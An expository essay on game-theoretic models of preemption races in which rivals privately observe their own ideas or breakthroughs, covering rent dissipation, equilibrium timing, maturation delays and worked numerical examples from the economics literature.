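# Preemption races when each rival privately observes its own progress

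## Races to move first, and what can be hidden in them

In a preemption game, moving first is better than moving second, but each competitor would rather wait if it were alone. For example, a researcher with a new result could publish it now or spend another year making it much better. She can infer little from the fact that nobody else has published on the question, because anyone with the same result would also be keeping quiet while improving it. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) describes an academic in this position, who searches the literature, finds nothing and still cannot rule out a competitor. Waiting also adds risk, because the longer she develops the idea, the more likely it is that somebody else will have it too.

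Firms face the same choice in deciding when to patent an invention or enter a new market. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, trace the problem back to an older one in game theory, the duel, in which each shooter's aim improves with time and the guns may be noisy or silent. In all these cases one act ends the race, whether it is patenting, publishing, investing or releasing a product. We call that act claiming priority.

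### What the leader earns

The simplest version of the game has only one payoff curve, L(t). This is the payoff to the leader, the competitor who moves first, from moving at date t, discounted to the start of the game so that payoffs at different dates are comparable. The loser gets nothing. L(t) is negative before some date T1 because moving would cost more than it brings in. It crosses zero at T1, rises to a peak at T2 and then declines, since further waiting mostly postpones income.

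Bobtcheff and Mariotti give a business example with an explicit formula. A market has room for one firm. Profit from it starts at P(0) a year and grows at rate μ, entry costs C whenever it happens, and the discount rate is r. Then

L(t) = e^(−rt) [ e^(μt) P(0)/(r − μ) − C ].

Suppose that profit starts at 1 a year and grows by 5 percent, that the discount rate is 10 percent, and that entry costs 25. The formula becomes

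L(t) = 20e^(−0.05t) − 25e^(−0.1t).

Entering at once loses 5. At T1 = 4.46 years, annual profit has grown to 1.25, and the growing stream of profit from then on is worth 25, the cost of entry, so entry breaks even. At T2 = 18.33 years, annual profit reaches 2.5, which equals a year's interest on the entry cost. Before T2, delaying entry by a year saves more in interest than it gives up in profit, and after T2 the reverse is true. The payoff from entering therefore peaks at T2, where L(T2) = 4.

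T2 is therefore the date a firm would pick if no rival could interfere. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) uses the term "stand-alone investment time" for a date of this kind. Two classic papers from the 1980s gave opposite answers on whether any firm gets to wait that long.

### When rivals can see everything

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out what happens when two such firms compete and neither can commit in advance to when it will enter. Both firms can enter from the start, both know this, and each sees immediately if the other enters.

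If firm A plans to enter at year 18.33, firm B can enter at year 17 and earn 3.98 instead of nothing. But if B plans to enter at year 17, A does better by entering at year 16 and earning 3.94. Entering slightly earlier reduces the prize only a little and wins all of it, so the same reasoning applies again. The prize is 2.93 at year 10 and 0.41 at year 5. The undercutting stops only at year 4.46, when being first is worth no more than being second. One firm enters at that time, T1, and makes no profit. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of this literature by Hoppe (2002), gives the same backward argument as the intuition for a much more technical proof.

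The chain is called unravelling, and the winner's loss of profit from moving too early is called rent dissipation. The winner loses the missing 4 by paying for entry almost fourteen years before the best date, and none of it goes to the loser. Customers get the product that much sooner, so rent dissipation is a loss to the competitors but not necessarily to anyone else.

The argument has a problem at T1. A firm gains nothing by entering then, and is willing to enter only if the slightest delay would give its rival the lead, but both firms lose money if they enter together. Fudenberg and Tirole dealt with this by treating continuous time as an infinitely fine grid of dates, with a special kind of randomized strategy on it. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, checked this method by solving the game on ordinary grids and letting the gaps between dates shrink. In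 the only symmetric equilibrium (a pair of identical plans from which neither firm wants to depart), the time of first entry converges to T1, and each firm is equally likely to enter first.

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, started from the same trade-off between the profits of adopting first and the savings from adopting later. In her model, however, each firm commits at the outset to an adoption date it cannot change. Bobtcheff and Mariotti show how such commitments would affect the market with room for one firm. Suppose firm A commits to enter at T2, which is year 18.33. If B enters at year 10, it has the market to itself for about eight years and earns profits worth 4.13 in starting-date money. Then A enters, and price competition eliminates both firms' profits. B's entry cost is worth 9.20, so it loses about 5. B would also lose money at every other entry date,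 so it stays out, and A enters at T2 and keeps the full 4.

So in the same market, the first move comes at 4.46 with no profit if firms cannot commit to a date, and at 18.33 with all of the profit if they can. Hoppe notes that commitment is equivalent to infinitely long information lags, because a firm that never learns of its rival's entry cannot react to it and might as well have fixed its date in advance. This suggests that what firms can see of their rivals has a large effect on when they move. In Reinganum's model, the move itself is hidden. The researcher with her unpublished result worries about a different kind of secrecy, since a publication or a patent is public as soon as it happens and only what came before it is private.

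The zero profit at T1 also depends on the loser getting nothing. In the original models, the second firm adopts the technology later and earns something from it. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the leader then earns only as much as the follower, which is still more than nothing. They also found that this equality can fail with more than two firms, and that two firms can both wait and adopt late together when there is little to gain from preempting. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler found that with three firms, the fight to be second can become so intense, and happen so early, that moving even earlier to be first is no longer worthwhile, so the first two firms enter at the same moment. The two-player, winner-take-all race is the harshest case, but because second place in science is often worth little, it is the natural starting point for studying scientific priority.

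### Reading a rival's silence

In Fudenberg and Tirole's game, each firm knows that its rival exists and is ready to move. A firm that doesn't know this has to judge how likely it is, and a few simple tools are enough for much of that analysis.

The hazard rate of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose 100 laboratories are seeking the same result, and 20 find it in the first year and 16 in the second. The hazard rate is 20 percent per year in both years, because 16 is 20 percent of the 80 laboratories that had not found it by the end of the first. If F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t, the hazard rate is F′(t)/(1 − F(t)).

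A competitor deciding whether to wait a little longer has to compare the growth rate of the leader's payoff with the rival's hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that the rival moves, given that it hasn't yet. In the worked example, the leader's payoff is growing at about 10.7 percent a year in year 10, so a short wait is worthwhile only if the rival's hazard rate is below that. By year 15 the payoff is growing at only 2.2 percent a year, so even a small hazard rate is enough to make moving immediately the better choice.

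These models often treat discoveries as Poisson arrivals, events whose hazard rate stays the same however long the wait has been. With a rate of ρ per year, the chance of at least one arrival within t years is 1 − e^(−ρt). A laboratory that averages one improvement every two years (ρ = 0.5) has a 39 percent chance of making at least one in the coming year. If it makes none, its chance for the following year is still 39 percent.

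If nobody has published yet, the researcher is less likely to have a rival. She can calculate the change by Bayesian updating, the revision of a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose she initially puts the chance that she has a rival at 50 percent, and believes a rival would have published by now with probability 60 percent. In 100 situations like hers, 50 contain no rival and 20 contain a rival who has not published, so the chance that she has a rival falls from 50 percent to 20 in 70, or about 29 percent.

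The 60 percent in that sum depends on how a rival would behave, which depends in turn on what the rival believes about her. Most models in this field resolve this circularity with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply at every point in the game, given beliefs that the players update from what they have observed.

### Five things a rival can hide

Silence was reassuring in that calculation because the only uncertainty was whether a rival existed. It has a different meaning when the rival may be hiding something other than its existence.

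The most basic uncertainty is whether a rival exists at all. In *Playing with Ghosts in a Dynkin Game*, De Angelis and Ekström (2019) give each player a starting probability that the other is real, which falls when an attractive moment passes and nobody acts. One of their examples is house buyers, who seldom know how many other offers are coming. Bobtcheff and Mariotti consider a rival who may not have come into play yet. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else has had the idea, but the continued absence of a publication is evidence that nobody has.

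A researcher can also know who her competitors are but not whether any of them has had a breakthrough, the event that first allows a competitor to claim priority. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models this case. Each researcher has her breakthrough in private and then chooses a maturation delay, which is how long she lets the result improve before disclosing it.

Much research advances in steps rather than through a single breakthrough, so each competitor's secret is how far it has got. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, improvements of random size reach each competitor as Poisson arrivals that only that competitor can see. The players are like firms that keep refining an invention before they file for a patent. A rival that hasn't filed may have made progress, but not yet enough to want to file.

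When rivals can fail privately, their silence may be bad news about the project. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) gives the example of a pharmaceutical firm that detects a side effect serious enough to keep its drug off the market and drops the project without telling anyone. From outside, it looks just like a firm that is still gathering evidence. A competitor with a similar drug should therefore worry about finding itself in front, because the others may have held back for a good reason. The published version, *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (2025), calls this a winner's curse. It requires a common value, meaning that the rivals' projects all have the same unknown worth. With private values, where a firm's progress affects only the worth of its own project, a rival's hidden failure would just mean one fewer competitor.

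A rival may also have decided to stop advancing its technology and keep earning from what it has already built. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) calls this "stopping", whereas in most preemption games the word means ending the race by claiming priority. Its motivating example is competition between AI companies, where pushing the frontier raises the risk of a disaster that ends everyone's profits. When that risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. But if news of a halt arrives after a random delay, a firm that has stopped will appear to be racing until the news arrives.

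Real competitors can hide several of these things at once. A company that has announced nothing may be close to a release, stuck, or out of the race, and an outsider usually can't tell which. The models mostly include only one secret at a time to keep the mathematics manageable, so a result about one secret may not hold for another.

"Slower" is ambiguous as well. Along the curve L(t), the value of a move depends only on its date, and up to T2 a later move is more valuable. This no longer holds when a result improves from the day of its own breakthrough. Suppose one laboratory makes its breakthrough in year 2 and publishes in year 5, while another makes its breakthrough in year 6 and publishes in year 7. If their work improves at the same pace, the second laboratory publishes later but has the less finished result, because its work has matured for one year rather than three. Secrecy could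 therefore slow a race by delaying the first move, or by lengthening the time between breakthrough and publication, which improves the result.

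## Not knowing whether a rival exists

Bobtcheff and Mariotti model the case of the researcher with an unpublished idea. Two players each get the same idea at a random date, and neither can see whether the other has it yet. A player can move at any time once she has the idea, and the first move ends the game. The player who moves first, at time t, collects L(t), and the other gets nothing. A player learns for certain that she had a rival only if the rival moves first.

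Each player has had the idea by date t with probability F(t). Both players know F, the dates on which they have the idea are independent, and the hazard rate of F never falls. The payoff depends on the date of the move and not on how long the player has had the idea, as it would if the market matured while the invention stayed the same. If both players move at the same instant, both lose money, but in equilibrium this has probability zero.

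In the earlier example of a market with room for one firm, a lone firm would enter at year 18.33 and earn 4. Competition between two firms that can see each other would bring entry forward to year 4.46, and both would earn nothing. Now suppose the idea of entering occurs to each firm at a constant rate of 0.1 per year, or after ten years on average.

### Working out when they move

It is easiest to start with the late dates and work backwards. Suppose the rival moves as soon as she has the idea. Her hazard rate is then just the hazard rate of F, 10 percent a year. A player should therefore wait as long as the payoff's growth rate, L′(t)/L(t), is above 10 percent. That growth rate is enormous just after year 4.46, when the payoff is barely above zero, and it falls steadily to zero at year 18.33. It passes 10 percent at year 10.22. Bobtcheff and Mariotti call this date T2*, and it solves

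L′(T2*)/L(T2*) = F′(T2*)/(1 − F(T2*)).

From T2* on, each player moves as soon as she has the idea.

Before T2*, moving at once can't be an equilibrium. If the rival moved at once, her hazard rate would be only 10 percent while the payoff was growing faster than that, so a player would do better to wait until year 10.22. But the players can't all wait until then either. A given rival has had the idea by year 10.22 with probability 64 percent, and if she were sure to wait for that exact date, a player could move the day before and beat her while giving up almost none of the payoff. The same objection rules out any other single date on which a rival is likely to move. The moves therefore have to be spread out over time, and players will spread them out only if every date in the range is equally good.

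Let G(t) be the probability that a given player has moved by date t. Someone who plans to move at t wins if the rival has not moved by then, so she expects (1 − G(t))L(t). She is indifferent between dates only if this stays constant:

(1 − G(t)) L(t) = constant, which is the same as G′(t)/(1 − G(t)) = L′(t)/L(t).

The rival's hazard rate must equal the payoff's growth rate at every date in the range. If the payoff is growing by 20 percent a year, the rival must move at a rate of 20 percent a year.

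It remains to find the constant. Everyone who gets the idea before T2* has moved by T2*, so G(T2*) = F(T2*), and a player who waits until that date expects (1 − F(T2*))L(T2*). At the earliest date on which anyone moves, T1*, there is no risk that the rival has already gone, so a player who moves then gets L(T1*). The two must be equal:

L(T1*) = (1 − F(T2*)) L(T2*).

In the example, L(10.22) is 3, and there is a 36 percent chance that the rival still lacks the idea at that date. The right-hand side is therefore 1.08, and the payoff curve first reaches 1.08 at year 5.97. So nobody moves before year 5.97, however early they get the idea. Players who have the idea by year 10.22 move between years 5.97 and 10.22, and players who get it later move immediately.

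Bobtcheff and Mariotti prove that every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the game produces this same distribution of moving dates, but equilibria can differ in which player takes which date. In one equilibrium, players who had the idea earlier also move earlier. A player who had it at the very start moves at year 5.97, one who had it at year 5 moves at year 7.19, and one who had it at year 8 moves at year 8.53. Bobtcheff and Mariotti find this artificial, because the date of the idea does not affect what a move is worth. They prefer the one equilibrium in which a player who has had the idea for years behaves just like a player who has just had it. Both then choose their dates at random, with probabilities that add up to the same G(t). An outsider who saw only the dates of the moves could not tell which of the two equilibria the players were following.

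### From no rival to a certain one

Anyone who has the idea before year 5.97 can expect to earn 1.08, about a quarter of what she would earn alone. That fraction depends on how fast ideas arrive. The same two equations give the other rows of this table.

| Rate at which each player gets the idea | First possible move (T1*) | End of waiting (T2*) | Value of an early idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | year 18.33 | year 18.33 | 4 |
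| 0.01 per year | year 11.60 | year 16.59 | 3.36 |
| 0.1 per year | year 5.97 | year 10.22 | 1.08 |
| 1 per year | year 4.47 | year 5.39 | 0.003 |
| Both known to be present | year 4.46 | year 4.46 | 0 |

As the rate falls towards zero, a player who has the idea behaves as if she had no rival, and the outcome approaches Reinganum's, in which firms commit to their dates. As the rate rises, each player becomes nearly sure that she has a rival, and the outcome approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's. At a rate of one idea a year, the opening date is already within two days of theirs.

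In the second row, where the rate is 0.01, players become willing to move at year 11.60, almost seven years before the ideal date, even though a given rival has only an 11 percent chance of having had the idea by then. Moving this early costs a player only a sixth of her profit, because the payoff curve is fairly flat near its peak.

The model makes the demanding assumption that players know the arrival rate. A researcher can rarely tell whether her idea is the kind that occurs to a given competitor once in ten years or once in a hundred, yet the opening dates for those two rates in the table differ by more than five years.

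Bobtcheff and Mariotti conclude from comparisons like these that private information tends to reduce rent dissipation. It does in the example, but the comparison with year 4.46 changes two things. The rival's idea is now secret, and she may not have it yet. Some of the extra profit arises because there is sometimes no rival, which would help a player even if everyone could see who had the idea.

### Why the pressure changes over time

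In the example, ideas arrive at a steady rate, but no one moves before the opening date, year 5.97. By then a given player has had the idea with probability 45 percent and, if so, has been holding it back. Players who have been waiting then start to move, so a given rival's hazard rate jumps from zero to 59 percent a year. It falls to 21 percent by year 8 and to 10 percent by year 10.22, when no one is still holding back an idea and moves come only from new ideas.

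With two players, the hazard rate of the first move is twice as high. The chance that somebody moves within a year of the opening date is 58 percent. Half of all races have had a first move by year 6.7, and 13 percent are still undecided at year 10.22.

After that date the hazard rate of the first move follows the hazard rate of new ideas. Bobtcheff and Mariotti allow the rate of new ideas to rise, for instance because a field is attracting more attention, and so predict that patent activity should start high, decline, and then pick up again in a U shape. The decline is the more robust part of this prediction because it follows from the shape of the payoff curve, while the recovery happens only if ideas come faster over time. With a constant arrival rate, as in the example, the hazard rate of the first move falls and then stays flat.

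Before year 5.97, a rival's silence carries no information, because nobody would move that early even with the idea. Just after year 5.97, each silent month is strong evidence that the rival does not have the idea.

### A reputation for not having the idea

Let q(t) be the probability that the rival still lacks the idea at date t, given that nobody has moved. Until T1* this is just 1 − F(t), which falls from 100 percent to 55 percent in the example. Between T1* and T2* it is

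q(t) = (1 − F(t)) L(t)/L(T1*),

and it climbs back to 77 percent at year 7, 90 percent at year 8 and 100 percent at year 10.22. So at the moment when waiting stops altogether, each player is certain that a silent rival does not have the idea. What makes her move at once is the chance that the rival gets it tomorrow, because a rival who got it tomorrow would also move at once.

Bobtcheff and Mariotti describe q(t) as a reputation. Before T2*, a player who has the idea benefits if her rival thinks she doesn't, because the rival then waits longer. She maintains that impression by staying silent.

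In *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992), each firm is unsure what kind of firm its rival is. Some firms are innovators, which can adopt a new technology first. Others are imitators, which lack the staff or equipment to go first but can copy a rival that has done so. Each firm knows only its own type. Suppose innovators were certain to adopt at the early date at which rents would vanish. If an innovator did nothing at that date, its rival would conclude that it was an imitator and wait for the best date to adopt. This gives the innovator a good reason to do nothing, so certain early adoption cannot be an equilibrium. Instead, innovators hold off for a while and then adopt at random dates, and each has adopted by the peak of the payoff curve if its rival hasn't done so first.

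A firm's type never changes in Hendricks's model, but a player in Bobtcheff and Mariotti's game may lack the idea today and have it next week, which makes the reputation harder to keep. Suppose a player has been silent up to year 7 and has a reputation of 77 percent. With probability 23 percent she moves within the next year, and her reputation drops to zero. Otherwise it rises to 90 percent. Her expected reputation after the year is therefore 70 percent, and the loss matches the 10 percent rate at which new ideas arrive. If her type were fixed, her expected reputation would have stayed at 77 percent. Because of this decline, waiting ends at year 10.22 in the example, whereas an innovator in Hendricks's model may wait until the peak.

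Hendricks also cites McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment with the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot. Unravelling implies that the first player should stop immediately, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results fitted well with a model in which players think there is a small chance that their opponent is an altruist who never stops first. The experiment supports the idea that small doubts can hold off unravelling, but it doesn't test doubts about whether an opponent exists, because the subjects all knew they had one.

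### A rival who is there from the start or never

In De Angelis and Ekström's game the rival is either there from the beginning or never comes, and both players watch the value of the prize fluctuate at random. When they start with the same probability p that the other is real, and the prize is not yet too tempting, each expects

(1 − p) V,

where V is what the game would be worth to her alone. The reasoning is the same as before. A player must be indifferent between all the dates she might choose, including the very last one, her ideal date. If she waits that long she wins only when there is no rival, so every other date must be worth that much too.

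The same argument applies to the market example, where V is 4. If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a rival, an early idea is worth 2, the first possible move comes at year 7.63, and a firm may wait until as late as year 18.33. Its belief that a rival exists falls to 25 percent by year 10.22 and to zero by year 18.33. Since no new rival can appear, a firm that has become sure it has no rival can safely wait for the full prize.

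*The de Finetti problem with unknown competition* (2022) proposes (1 − p)V as a rule of thumb for games in which the possible rival decides only when to stop, and notes that there is no general proof yet.

When the two players disagree about how likely a rival is, the more worried player faces less danger than her own estimate suggests. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a rival and player 2 thinks there is an 80 percent chance. If player 2 waited for her ideal date, she could be sure of only 20 percent of V, but in equilibrium both players get 80 percent. Player 2 does this well because player 1 mostly waits, while player 2 moves early with four times the intensity. De Angelis and Ekström call this the benefit of wariness. Player 1 would also lose nothing by announcing that she exists, because the payoffs depend only on the smaller of the two probabilities, which is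 her own estimate.

### If the loser gets something, or ideas come together

So far the loser has gone home with nothing, except in Hendricks's model. Ekström and Wang (2024), in *Dynkin ghost games with asymmetry and consolation*, let the loser of De Angelis and Ekström's game carry on and earn a smaller prize, for example by investing later at a higher cost. Provided the loser would not want to use this second chance before the winner's ideal date, the value for equally worried players becomes

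(1 − p) V + p W,

where W is the value of the second chance on its own. There is now also a range in which coming second is worth more than moving immediately. Nobody moves there, even if she is almost sure that she has a rival.

Bobtcheff and Mariotti say that their model could include a prize for the loser without new conceptual difficulty. In the example, if ideas arrive at 0.1 per year and a beaten player who has the idea receives a prize worth 1 in starting-date money, the first possible move shifts from year 5.97 to year 7.12, and the end of waiting from year 10.22 to year 11.43. Two firms that could see each other would also wait longer, until year 5.85 instead of 4.46, so the gap between the hidden and the visible race gets slightly smaller.

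In Hendricks's model the loser's payoff matters more. He approximates the leader's and the follower's payoffs by straight lines that rise at rates a and b, with a the larger. They start from the date at which leading and following are worth the same, which is when firms without doubts would adopt, and run to the leader's peak. If q is the initial probability that a rival is an imitator, innovators are sure to hold off for a fraction

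q^((a − b)/a)

of that window. With a 1 percent doubt, and a follower's payoff that rises nine-tenths as fast as the leader's, they hold off for 63 percent of it. If the follower's payoff rises half as fast, the figure is 10 percent, and if it hardly rises at all, about 1 percent. Hendricks argues that arbitrarily small doubts are enough to prevent rent dissipation. They do stop it from being complete, but in a race where second place is worth little, a tiny doubt rescues only a tiny part of the rent.

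The other assumption a researcher might question is independence. In Bobtcheff and Mariotti's model, a player who gets the idea learns nothing about whether her rival has it. That is reasonable if the players' ideas come from unrelated sources. But suppose the idea came to her while she was reading a newly released dataset that every group in her field is also reading. Her success is then evidence that others have succeeded too, so she should worry more about being preempted from the day she has the idea. If both players always got the idea on the same day and knew this, neither would have anything to hide, and they would be back at year 4.46. Conversely, if the idea depends on an instrument that only one laboratory can have, that laboratory knows it has no rival and can take its time.

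## A private breakthrough that improves with time

In Bobtcheff and Mariotti's game, a player who gets the idea today can earn as much by moving tomorrow as a player who has had it for ten years. That may be true of a firm entering a growing market, but a scientific result usually needs work before it is worth much. In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff and colleagues use Charles Darwin as an example. From 1856 he was torn between writing a full account of natural selection and quickly publishing a short paper. In 1858 a parcel from Alfred Russel Wallace convinced him that he was about to lose priority, and he decided to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages.

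In the model, two researchers start from a date zero that both know, such as the day of a discovery that opens up a field. Each has a breakthrough at a random date τ, which only she observes, and then chooses a maturation delay m. The first to disclose wins everything. The winner's payoff, discounted to the date of her breakthrough, is L(m, τ). It is zero if she discloses at once, rises until the delay reaches M(τ), the delay she would choose if she had no rival, and then falls.

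G(τ), which corresponds to F in Bobtcheff and Mariotti's game, is the probability that a given researcher has had her breakthrough by date τ. The two breakthrough dates are independent. L can depend on τ as well as on m because the tools for developing a result may improve over time, but they are assumed to improve slowly enough that, at any given date, one more month of work adds proportionally more to a newer result than to an older one. This assumption ensures that a researcher with a later breakthrough also discloses later.

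### When to stop maturing

Suppose that a rival who discloses at date t had her breakthrough at date φ(t). If she has not disclosed by t, her breakthrough must come after φ(t), which has probability 1 − G(φ(t)). A researcher with a breakthrough at τ who plans to disclose at t therefore expects

[1 − G(φ(t))] L(t − τ, τ).

As in the earlier game, the best date is the one at which the proportional gain from waiting equals the rival's hazard rate:

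L₁(t − τ, τ)/L(t − τ, τ) = φ′(t) G′(φ(t))/(1 − G(φ(t))).

L₁ is the rate at which L rises with the delay. On the right, G′/(1 − G) is the hazard rate of breakthroughs, and φ′(t) converts it into a hazard rate of disclosures. If everyone waits equally long, φ′ is 1, and researchers disclose results at the rate they find them. If delays are getting shorter, φ′ is above 1, because researchers disclose more than a month's worth of breakthroughs each month.

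When both researchers follow the same plan, τ equals φ(t), and the condition becomes a differential equation. It is easier to read in terms of the delay μ(τ) that follows a breakthrough at date τ. With h(τ) for the hazard rate of breakthroughs,

μ′(τ) = h(τ) L(μ, τ)/L₁(μ, τ) − 1.

As an illustration, suppose that a result's value is proportional to the time it has matured, so that L(m) = m e^(−rm), and that each researcher has her breakthrough at a constant rate λ. One more year of work on a result that is m years old adds a fraction 1/m to its value, and discounting takes away r. If both researchers always wait equally long, the rival's hazard rate is λ. The condition is then 1/m − r = λ, or

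m = 1/(r + λ).

With a discount rate of 5 percent and one breakthrough every five years on average (λ = 0.2), the delay is 4 years. At that point the result is improving by 25 percent a year, which equals the 5 percent discount rate plus the 20 percent annual risk of losing the race. A researcher with no rival would wait 1/r, or 20 years.

The winner's result is therefore a fifth as mature as it would have been without competition. Her payoff falls by less, from the 7.36 she could have earned alone to 3.27, because she gets it sixteen years sooner. If both researchers had their breakthroughs on the same day and knew it, they would disclose at once and earn nothing.

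In this race, the researcher who has her breakthrough first always discloses first, so the hurry to disclose lowers quality without changing the winner. But neither researcher can use this fact, because neither knows whether she is first, even when her rival has stayed silent. From year 4 on, a rival who has not disclosed cannot have had a breakthrough more than four years ago, but there is a 55 percent chance that she has had one since, and that chance stays the same for as long as the race lasts. In Bobtcheff and Mariotti's game, by contrast, a player eventually becomes certain that a silent rival has nothing.

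### Why there is only one equilibrium

Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that the race has only one equilibrium. Several might seem possible, some with patient researchers and some with hasty ones, because a researcher who waits is less likely to be preempted if her rival also waits longer.

The first step is to show that the two researchers must behave alike. Suppose that after a breakthrough on the first day, one of them would disclose earlier than the other. The other could not disclose before her, so she could safely wait a little longer. Their delays after a first-day breakthrough must therefore be equal, and from there the same equation governs both researchers' behavior. That leaves only the length of the first delay to determine.

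In the illustration, the first delay must be 4 years. Suppose it were 4.1. A result of that age is improving by slightly less than 20 percent a year after discounting, so a researcher would wait that long only if her rival disclosed at slightly less than 20 percent a year. But breakthroughs keep arriving at 20 percent a year, so disclosures would fall behind them and later delays would have to be longer. Results would then be older when disclosed and improving even more slowly, which would widen the gap. By year 13, a researcher with a new breakthrough would wait 20 years, and after that researchers would wait longer than they would with no rival at all, which makes no sense. If the first delay were 3.9 years, the same process would run in reverse, and by year 13 researchers would disclose immediately and earn nothing.

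The general proof also assumes that the delay a lone researcher would choose does not grow towards infinity as the breakthrough date gets later, and that the payoff curve bends enough for two different paths to keep moving apart.

This argument is stronger as mathematics than as a prediction about people. It rules out 4.1 years because of what would happen in year 13, but both researchers would still be without a breakthrough by then in fewer than one race in a hundred. Two real researchers who settled on 4.1 years would therefore have little chance to discover their mistake. The model is more convincing about the rough size of the delay and what makes it longer or shorter.

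### Faster discovery and faster development

Research can become more productive because breakthroughs come more often or because researchers get more out of each one. The table shows how several changes affect the delay in the illustration.

| Change | Delay with no rival | Delay in the race |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0.05, λ = 0.2) | 20 years | 4 years |
| Breakthroughs come twice as often | 20 years | 2.2 years |
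| Four rivals instead of one | 20 years | 1.2 years |
| Value grows twice as fast at every age | 20 years | 4 years |
| Value grows with the square of the delay | 40 years | 8 years |

When breakthroughs come twice as often, each researcher's rival is more dangerous, so both disclose sooner. The average wait for the first disclosure falls from 6.5 years to about 3.5, but the result has matured for only a little over half as long. Extra rivals have the same effect, because each researcher responds to the combined rate at which all the others have breakthroughs. An outsider who counted patents or papers would see research speeding up and might miss the decline in quality. Bobtcheff and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a rising number of patents per dollar of research spending may overstate the growth in productivity.

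If better development makes every result twice as valuable at every age, the delay stays at 4 years, because both the gain from waiting and the loss from being beaten double. Delays get longer only if value grows faster relative to its current level, as in the last row. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that a lone researcher would care about the highest payoff she could reach, not about this proportional growth as such. A researcher in a race does care about it, because each time she waits she risks everything her result is already worth.

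Changing the rewards can raise the proportional growth of the expected reward. If a department rewards ordinary publications little and papers in the top few journals a great deal, another year of work raises the expected reward by a larger fraction, and researchers take more risk to publish in those journals. A consolation prize also lengthens delays, since a researcher who can still publish follow-up work in a lesser journal loses less if beaten. The two policies partly conflict, because generous consolation prizes make the rewards less steep.

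The effect of impatience depends on why maturing is useful. In the illustration, doubling the discount rate to 10 percent shortens the delay from 4 years to 3.3. But Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider researchers who compete for a fixed reward and mature their papers to get through refereeing faster. Impatient researchers then wait longer before submitting, because they are keener to avoid a long review. Using a formula from the paper that also gives 4 years at a discount rate of 5 percent, doubling the rate lengthens the delay to 6.7 years. The paper predicts that assistant professors hoping for tenure submit more finished work than tenured colleagues, but this prediction relies on the second account. It could fail if the main benefit of more work is a better paper rather than a faster decision.

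Shorter delays hurt the competitors but not necessarily society, since the public gets results sooner and can build on them. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, study this question in a closely related model. Firms have secret breakthroughs at a constant rate, the value of an invention then grows at a diminishing rate, and each patent starts a race for the next invention. Fear of being beaten makes firms patent too early. But a firm that may not take part in the next race has less reason to start it, so it may patent too late.

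To see which effect is larger, Hopenhayn and Squintani fit the model to figures from the US seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s. They find that the best research time would be 43 percent longer than the time firms actually take, and that the inventions firms patent are worth only 62 percent as much to society as the best ones would be. Weakening patents until the industry could support only two of its four firms would raise welfare by 46 percent. Almost all of this gain comes from having fewer rivals, since weaker patents would raise welfare by only 5 percent if the number of firms stayed the same. Hopenhayn and Squintani could not observe how fast an unpatented seed variety improves, so they chose the growth rates that best reproduced the industry's research times and returns. They report that their results are not sensitive to the model's parameters.

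### How delays change during a race

With a constant breakthrough rate, the delay is the same throughout the race. If breakthroughs become more frequent as the field develops, delays shrink, so the most finished results tend to come from the earliest breakthroughs. If breakthroughs become less frequent, delays grow.

Delays must fall while h is rising, even though a higher h makes the right-hand side of the equation for μ′(τ) larger. If delays ever began to grow during this time, they would grow faster and faster and eventually exceed what a researcher without a rival would choose.

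Researchers also shorten their delays before the breakthrough rate rises. In the illustration, suppose that the rate is 0.1 for the first ten years and then jumps almost instantly to 0.4. After the jump, the delay is 2.2 years. If the rate had stayed at 0.1, the delay would have been 6.7 years throughout. With the jump ahead, it starts at 6.0 years and is down to 4.9 for a researcher who makes her breakthrough in year 5. She therefore discloses just before year 10, before any breakthrough has come at the faster rate. She hurries because rivals with slightly later breakthroughs are hurrying, and they hurry because of rivals later still, some of whom will face the faster rate. This is a mild form of unravelling. In the extreme form, everyone knows that all breakthroughs must come before a certain date, and delays shrink to zero as that date approaches.

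Better tools for developing results can offset the pressure to move early. If researchers with later breakthroughs can expect faster proportional growth from their results, they have more reason to wait. Better tools can also make a late result superior even though it matured for less time. Bobtcheff and colleagues compare researchers who keep adopting new techniques after a breakthrough with those limited to the techniques available on the day it happened. If the technology advances at a slowing pace, researchers who keep adopting new techniques produce better results, though they may spend less time on them.

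Improvements at other stages can backfire. Suppose journals get better at refereeing, so a rough manuscript loses less time in review. Authors then have less reason to polish their work before submitting it. If their rivals are becoming quicker at finding ideas, submissions can get so much rougher that the total time from breakthrough to publication goes up.

### A strong team against a weak one

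When one researcher has breakthroughs more often than the other, Bobtcheff and colleagues call her the hare and her rival the tortoise. The hare always lets her results mature longer than the tortoise does, although the names suggest the opposite.

We can test this on the illustration by giving a strong team a breakthrough rate of 0.2 and a weak team a rate of 0.05, or one breakthrough every 20 years on average. Both teams know these rates, and their results improve equally fast. Solving the paper's equations gives the following delays, in years.

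| Team and rival | Breakthrough on the first day | Breakthrough in year 5 | Very late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong team facing a weak one | 7.1 | 9.4 | 10 |
| Weak team facing a strong one | 7.1 | 5.4 | 4 |
| Strong team facing an equal | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Weak team facing an equal | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The strong team waits longer because its rival is less of a threat. Its own ability doesn't directly affect its delay. In the long run, each team's delay depends only on its rival's breakthrough rate. The strong team waits 1/(r + 0.05) = 10 years, and the weak team waits 1/(r + 0.2) = 4 years. Without competition, both would wait 20 years.

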